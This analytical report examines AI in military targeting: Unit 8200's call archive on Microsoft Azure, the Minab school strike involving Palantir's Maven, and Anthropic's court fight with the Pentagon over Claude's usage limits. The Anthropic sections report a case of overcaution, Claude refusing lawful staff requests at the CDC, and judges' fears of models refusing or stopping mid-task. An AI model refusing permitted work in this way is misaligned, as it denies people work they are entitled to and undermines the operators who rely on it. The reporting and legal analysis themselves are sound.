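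The IDF says it investigates exceptional incidents. In April 2024 its drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers, in strikes with no known connection to Lavender. Within days the army had dismissed two officers and reprimanded three others. That inquiry began with a famous charity, a known convoy and an admitted mistake. If a family is bombed because a son was misidentified by the phone he carried, the army would have to accept that it had the wrong man before a similar inquiry could begin. The system's records could help if they preserve each person's score, the threshold on that day and how long an officer had the file open.

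### Unit 8200's archive on Microsoft's servers

Yossi Sariel, the commander who wrote the book about target machines, led Unit 8200 from early 2021 until late 2024. He resigned over the unit's part in failing to foresee the 7 October attack. In August 2025, *‘A million calls an hour’*, an investigation by The Guardian with +972 and Local Call, reported on his dealings with Microsoft. It drew on leaked company documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, so it is better documented than the reporting on Lavender.

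According to The Guardian, Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for moving secret data into a separate area of Azure, the company's cloud platform. From 2022 the unit used this area to store recordings of millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, usually for about a month. The unit previously had to choose whom to record, but the stored recordings let it listen to past calls by anyone it became interested in. By July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units.

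Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped prepare air strikes. One said that before a strike in a crowded area, officers examined the calls of people near the target. Others credited the archive with preventing attacks on Israelis, and some said colleagues had used it to blackmail or detain people. The Guardian reported that the army used the archive alongside its target-recommendation software, but this is not evidence that Lavender ran on Azure.

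Microsoft said it had not known that the unit was storing civilians' calls, and that Nadella joined the meeting for only ten minutes and heard nothing about what the data contained. The documents suggest that some of its engineers knew more, because they expected audio files. The IDF claimed that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data, but Microsoft contradicted this by confirming that it had sold cloud storage and AI services to Israel's defence ministry.

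### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once. In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. This was weak reassurance because, as the company acknowledged in the same statement, it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own machines or what Israel's defense ministry does on other companies' clouds.

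After The Guardian's report in August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The lawyers and the company worked from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, and did not open the ministry's files. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

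Microsoft could not look inside the ministry's machines, but it had chosen not to read the files on its own servers. It had good commercial and ethical reasons, because few governments would store secrets with a firm that might read them. But the choice left Microsoft little ability to discover breaches of its rule against mass surveillance of civilians. Billing records show how much a customer stores and which services it uses, but not whose voices are in the recordings. The company learned of the alleged breach from leakers, about three years after the system began operating.

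Microsoft's own staff were another possible source of information. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported that senior people at the company worried that some employees in Israel had not been open with headquarters about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. An Israeli security clearance could also stop an employee from telling an American manager what a project was for. The head of Microsoft Israel and several other managers left in 2026, and the company temporarily put Microsoft France in charge of the subsidiary.

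### What it switched off, and where the data went

Microsoft disabled some of the subscriptions held by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, identified the unit as 8200 and described this as the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military during the war. Microsoft continued its other business with the ministry, including cybersecurity work and licences for Windows and Office. A critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that the company had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit".

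The unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted, 50 days after the August article. Davies and Abraham reported that the unit moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the article. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* put the amount at up to 8,000 terabytes. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the IDF commented, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the data ended up. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, reports that Israeli military officials said they had made backups and that the cutoff did not damage operations. The officials had an interest in playing down the effect, but their claim to have backups is plausible because a military that expects to lose a storage contract can usually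 copy its files.

Microsoft behaved much more predictably than SpaceX had in Ukraine. It relied on terms of service that it had already published, told the ministry what it had found and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate. No operation is known to have failed as a result. This process delayed the cutoff, which protected Israeli operations but also gave the unit time to move the archive elsewhere. A vendor that gives a military customer fair time to respond may be unable to stop the conduct it objects to, at least when a competitor sells the same service.

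In the weeks after 7 October, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help outside its normal contract to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. It has not explained what it refused or why. Deciding individual requests during a rescue effort brings a vendor's staff closer to military operations than cancelling a subscription does, but these earlier decisions drew far less attention.

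In June 2026 Microsoft closed the inquiry with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left Covington's factual findings unchanged. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it handles foreign security clearances, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These measures might reveal a problem sooner, but they would not let Microsoft see what a customer stores.

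Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other rights groups asked Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that contributes to serious abuses by the Israeli military and other Israeli government bodies. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the data protection regulator in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters, that the company's processing of the recordings had "facilitated war crimes" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). This is an allegation, but it gives the regulator a reason to demand records that Microsoft's own investigators chose not to open.

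The regulator may not have authority over such data wherever Israel stores it next. According to The Decoder's summary, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that defence units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Both companies agreed to build data centres in Israel under a government programme called Nimbus, which is meant to keep sensitive data away from foreign regulators. The ministry reportedly wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mostly for simpler products such as desktop software.

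## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Teachers had just begun calling parents to collect their children because of attacks elsewhere in the country. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

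Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, and Minab's prosecutor gave the same total in April. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, spoke of "168 murdered children", but 168 seems to be an earlier Iranian figure for all the dead. Al-Ahed News' *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*, which quotes him, also puts the number of children at 120. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), an Iranian-American journalist objected that only Iranian officials had confirmed any figures. The journalist also asked what boys were doing in a girls' school, though the school taught boys and girls on separate floors.

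### Who fired

A week after the strike, President Trump said Iran had done it. By then, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Their sources also said that the United States and Israel had divided up the targets, and that American forces were attacking naval sites in the south. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reported that weapons analysts had identified fragments from the school as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

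*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry. It draws on unnamed officials who worked on the inquiry and who said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The government has never publicly accepted this, and in July Trump said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened. The evidence that American forces fired is about as strong as it could be without an admission.

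### An old label

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier and never corrected the entry. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrances. By 2018 the walls were brightly painted and there was a football pitch. According to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. CNN reported in July that intelligence systems had also flagged the information on this target as out of date, and that users had ignored the warnings.

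This history is the best evidence against AI as the original cause. The United States made a very similar mistake in 1999, long before Maven. It bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because its databases still listed the embassy at an old address. At Minab, too, the outdated entry is enough to explain why a planner would have thought the building was military, but not why nobody caught the mistake in the weeks before the war.

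### What Maven did

Maven, Palantir's targeting software, combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. The officials said the school was entered into the system under its old label, along with many other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. Central Command had put the Guard's naval branch high on its list. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, including checking how each one served the operation's aims. Maven reduced much of that work to minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

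The United States almost certainly used AI tools in the campaign, and several officials say this target passed through one of them. But no public evidence shows that AI first proposed the school as a target. People had labelled it a Guard facility before the software processed it. It is also unclear whether the software ranked the school highly or officers picked it from a list the software arranged. Lavender, by contrast, reportedly added people to the Israeli military's target list whom no analyst had looked at before.

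AI may have contributed in a different way, because some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, and it did not do so for the school. It is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users often come to believe things about such tools that are not in the contracts. This differs from automation bias because the staff were relying on a check that apparently did not exist.

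Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and it has already found some, according to a person familiar with the work. So software could probably have caught the Minab error, although that does not mean Palantir had promised it would. The company employs former senior officers with security clearances inside Central Command's headquarters, where they keep Maven running. If these employees knew what the command's staff expected of Maven, a court applying *Boyle*'s duty to warn could ask whether they had corrected any mistaken expectations. *Koohi* would probably block a suit by the families in Minab before a court reached that question.

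### The checks that nobody made

The officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had left too little time to finalise the targets. But a basic check need not have taken long. The school had its own website. At half an hour per target, comparing 1,000 targets with recent images and an internet search would have taken 500 hours, or about two days for 20 analysts on 12-hour shifts.

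The Pentagon had teams for this kind of work, which mapped where civilians lived, estimated who might be present and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had expanded them after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed 10 civilians. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them, cutting several teams by about 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team went from 10 people to one, who would have needed about six weeks to do those 500 hours of checks alone.

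Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision to keep the teams out of planning. Such reviews were routine but not required, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site. A competent reviewer would probably have noticed the pitch and the painted walls, but would also have needed enough time and authority to get the target removed.

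### The unpublished inquiry

In March Hegseth announced that Central Command had appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said, according to Fox News. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command and had ordered the inquiry, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review.

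By September, officials said the main report had been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that he intended to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. By 10 November, after the elections, it had still not released the report.

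A military may have good reason to withhold parts of such a report, such as those that reveal how it gathers intelligence or which of its databases are unreliable. That is a reason to redact the report, but it has nothing to do with an election. If the reported timing is right, voters chose a new Congress without the government's own account of the strike, although they had the leaked one.

The Pentagon has announced no discipline and no compensation for the families. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States admitted its mistake within days. Within a year, it had agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and the CIA had dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China was in a far better position than Iran to demand such a response, and the United States was not at war with China.

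### War crime or mistake

In March, Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) called on the United States to investigate the strike as a war crime. In September, a UN fact-finding mission "found reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd (quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). The mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself and had been reckless about whether it was civilian. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

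The mission's finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The case for recklessness depends on what particular people knew. It is much stronger against an officer who read a warning that the file was out of date and approved the target anyway than against one who saw only the label. The unpublished inquiry may identify officers of both kinds. Without that evidence, a prosecutor could show that the military as a whole had the right information, but not that any one person ignored it.

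It is also unclear which court would hear the case. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but that would expose its own officials to prosecution. Al-Ahed News, an outlet affiliated with the Lebanese group Hezbollah, reported that an Iranian vice president said Iran had begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries, but no independent source has confirmed this. An American court would probably dismiss such a case for much the same reasons that the families of Flight 655 lost theirs, and European courts generally treat foreign states as immune from suits over their armed forces' conduct in war.

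### Congress's attempts

In March, 46 senators, nearly all of them Democrats, wrote to Trump asking about the strike and whether AI had played a part. On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports that warning, because the target went through a process that traditionally involves analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. More approvals would not have helped if everyone had relied on the same outdated entry.

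Congress may yet force the Pentagon to release the report. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give it to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, and a Senate draft has similar language. But the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete, so it could delay the deadline in the House bill. The committee also might not be able to publish the report.

Some members of Congress tried to hold Hegseth personally responsible. In November Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced eight articles of impeachment, one of which cited the cuts to the civilian protection teams and the deaths in Minab. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which in effect killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Massie was the only Republican to vote with the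 Democrats. The Democrats will control both chambers from January and could try again, but removing Hegseth would take two-thirds of the Senate, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026).

Parry (2026) reports in *Hegseth impeachment push* that Hegseth said the articles of impeachment "attack the chain of command" and criminalise troops who carry out lawful orders. That is a weak reply to the article on Minab, which concerned his own decision and blamed no soldier. Impeachment is one way the people at the top of the chain of command answer to elected legislators. In Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*, Republican congressman Warren Davidson had a better objection, that making Hegseth a scapegoat would let Congress and Trump avoid responsibility. The administration as a whole had demanded the huge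 first assault.

It is hard to tell from the vote what the House thought of Minab, because the resolution also covered the legality of the war, strikes on boats and the capture of Venezuela's president. Massie had wanted a separate vote on each article. Congress had already struggled to control the war. CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* reports that both chambers passed a measure in June ordering an end to the fighting, and the administration answered that hostilities had already ended.

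### What Anthropic knew

The Washington Post and others reported in March that the military was also using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, as part of Maven. One person familiar with the process said these tools had processed vast amounts of data during the war. None of this establishes whether anyone used Claude on the file on the school. A model like Claude can summarise intelligence reports or help to rank targets. If the school was described as a Guard facility in those reports, a summary would probably have repeated that description.

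In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not know whether Claude had been involved in the strike. He said such a use would not have broken Anthropic's limits, which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

The first statement is believable, because Claude was one component of another company's product, which the military ran on its own secure systems. Microsoft could at least see billing records for the Israeli archive on its servers. Anthropic would have needed the Pentagon or Palantir to tell it what officers had typed, and both had reasons to keep that secret. Maven's logs may show whether Claude helped select the school, if the military kept them. But if Anthropic still cannot find this out four months later, it also cannot assure the public that the military respects its limits.

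Amodei was probably also right about the limits. As far as anyone has reported, people reviewed and approved the target, and a Tomahawk flies to a location its operators chose. The limit on autonomous weapons requires a human decision, but not that the human has up-to-date information or enough time to check it. The Pentagon could therefore have accepted both of Anthropic's limits and still destroyed the school.

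Anthropic could have asked for a stricter term, such as a ban on using Claude to help prepare a strike on a building without recent images of it. But it could not have checked whether the military complied, and officers could fairly object to a software company setting their standards for intelligence. Palantir's update to Maven is a more promising approach because it warns officers about doubtful intelligence and leaves the decision to them. The Pentagon could have required that feature in the contract before the war.

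## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill with autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from covered defence work. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts, winning in San Francisco and losing in Washington.

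The lawsuits revealed emails, memos and sworn statements that both sides would normally have kept private. The fullest source is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Neither side disputed most of the facts she set out, although she chose which to stress.

### Claude's military work

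American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon used it "in connection with various military operations", according to an April order of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

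Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon treated those two limits as a security risk until the dispute became public.

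The government's lawyers later emphasized a problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and it refused some staff requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and the companies that supplied the service to fix this. Nobody at the agency seems to have thought the refusals were malicious, but the incident is an example of a model's built-in refusals getting in the way of lawful government work.

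### The "any lawful use" clause

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy. In a section of a memo on AI strategy headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's contracts for AI services.

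Under such a clause, the only limit on what the military does with the product is the law as the government's own lawyers read it. Both of Anthropic's limits excluded uses that the clause would allow. Anthropic was ruling out autonomous weapons that Directive 3000.09 would permit. Surveillance law also has gaps. For example, an agency can buy people's location histories from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could turn millions of these histories into individual profiles.

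Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Between December and March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

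These arguments rest on different kinds of authority. A manufacturer is well placed to say that its product is unreliable, and that objection would no longer apply if later models were reliable enough. But Anthropic has no special standing to decide that Congress's surveillance laws are out of date. In an email of 15 January, Amodei presented both limits as product advice, writing that they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. Anthropic also gave a moral reason, saying that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

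Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

### The ultimatum

By then the argument was also public. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against governments' abuse of AI, including in democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. News reports cited unnamed sources on the negotiations and quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

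Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

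Lin later thought the two threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. They could be consistent, since a government can badly need a supplier it does not trust. But a department that seriously expected sabotage would hardly want to force the company it suspected to keep supplying it.

On 26 February Amodei replied in a public statement. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do, and that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

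At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. He wrote that the decision about how the military fights belonged to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints.

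A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to run its payroll. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military reportedly went on using Claude as part of Maven.

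### Two laws, two designations

The Pentagon wrote its justification after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, also wrote the risk assessment, a four-page memo dated 2 March, the first working day after the announcement. He argued that a manageable business disagreement had grown into an unacceptable threat. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", become hostile in the press and questioned the use of its technology in an active operation. If the Pentagon kept Claude, he wrote, it would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

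On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed because it feared attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from systems for intelligence, command and weapons. Section 4713 of title 41 is part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey 2026) explains that the 2018 law lets a company challenge its exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) noted that it did not receive a written determination dated 3 March until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

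Michael meanwhile kept negotiating. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government's lawyers later told Lin that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever its contract said. That argument rules out the obvious defence of Michael's email, that an agreement would have removed the danger.

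Civilian agencies followed Trump's order at once. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission banned the model. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the measures. The company estimated that if the measures stayed in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars in total revenue in 2026.

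### How much control Anthropic had

Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot directly see how the military uses it, including what officers type into it, and cannot alter it or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the feature cannot block anything. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

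Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's executives, who had strong reason to play down their power. But the government runs the systems in question, so it was well placed to contradict them, and it offered no evidence that they were wrong. The government's account also changed. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during an operation. In a second sworn declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that live access to the model was not the department's "true concern".

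The fear of a sudden cutoff would have been much more reasonable with SpaceX and Starlink. Anthropic had already handed over its product, and could do little about it afterwards except decline to supply the next one.

Michael's claim about an approval role deserves more attention because a vendor with that power would have a place in the chain of command. He based it on a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him there that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get permission for an exception to one of its limits. Lin described this as an offer to relax the policy and found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations.

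Both descriptions can be accurate. The offer was a concession to the Pentagon because it allowed exceptions to the limit. But a commander facing incoming missiles would have to ask a company executive for permission to use a weapon. An absolute limit would intrude less on the chain of command, because officers would know in advance that they needed another tool, and nobody at Anthropic would rule on a particular attack. If Michael's account is right, the company's attempt to be flexible gave the Pentagon its best argument.

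The accusation that Anthropic had questioned an operation was weaker. It concerned a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another of the Pentagon's software suppliers. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the operation's legality, its morality or simply Claude's ability to do the task. Anthropic took no action to stop the use of Claude in the operation, and before the February orders Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

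The remaining risks are that Claude's training can make it decline a request and that an update could make it decline more, by design or by accident. The Pentagon's tests should catch a model that plainly refuses to help with targeting, but they could miss a rare fault. If a model wrongly refused one relevant request in 10,000, testers who tried 1,000 such requests would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. This is a serious reason for caution about all large AI models. The government conceded to Lin that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company.

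### Judge Lin's ruling

In March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court while the case went on. In August, she struck down Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under section 3252.

Lin's reading of the statute is the most persuasive part of the ruling. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that Congress had meant hidden attacks, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them for months. She reasoned that if stubbornness in a negotiation made a supplier an adversary, the definition would no longer restrict the defence secretary at all.

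She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps meant to prevent misuse of the power. The law required him to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He asserted that none were available but did not discuss any. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military suppliers from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

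Lin held that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a matter of public concern, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin pointed to Hegseth's complaints about the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and to Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

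The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly. The February ultimatum gives this some support, because Hegseth tied the penalty to the clause, not to anything the company had said. Lin answered that Hegseth first made the threat after the dispute had reached the newspapers, and carried it out on 27 February, the day after Amodei's statement. But 27 February was also the deadline, so the timing fits both explanations. Michael's memo is better evidence for Lin's view. So is the breadth of the orders, because a worry about sabotage in weapons systems does not explain a ban at a housing finance agency.

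Lin also found a breach of due process, because the government had given Anthropic no notice of the evidence against it and no chance to reply before acting. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about the Pentagon's listing of Hesai as a "Chinese military company". In that case, the court required notice and an opportunity to respond. Notice might have mattered in Anthropic's case, because the company could quickly have explained that it had no way to switch Claude off.

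The government did win on one claim. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked the constitutional power to issue his order. She also left the Pentagon free to lawfully end its contracts with the company and choose another supplier.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department* (2026) that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty for commanders when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". His concern is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin allowed. It justifies a designation only if the Pentagon cannot remove Claude by ordinary means. The government argued that it could not, because Claude also reaches the military inside other companies' products. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this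 problem in his memo and that the normal purchasing rules seemed able to handle subcontractors.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit (2026) was more cautious from the start, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

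Anthropic argued in its brief, quoted by MLex, that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems". Former judges, retired officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The docket lists only one accepted outside brief for the government, from Thayer. At the May hearing, however, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

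On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report published by myMotherLode. Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

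The majority's ruling differs from Lin's partly because the two laws are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns an adversary, while section 4713 covers any person who might manipulate a product, so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. It had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252.

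Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This can be consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not shut Claude down, because a model's training can make it stop in the middle of a task, as Claude in effect did at the public health agency. In that case, however, the danger comes from built-in refusals, which other vendors' models also have.

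Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News report). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this is almost certainly an error, since she would then have had little reason to dissent on the point.

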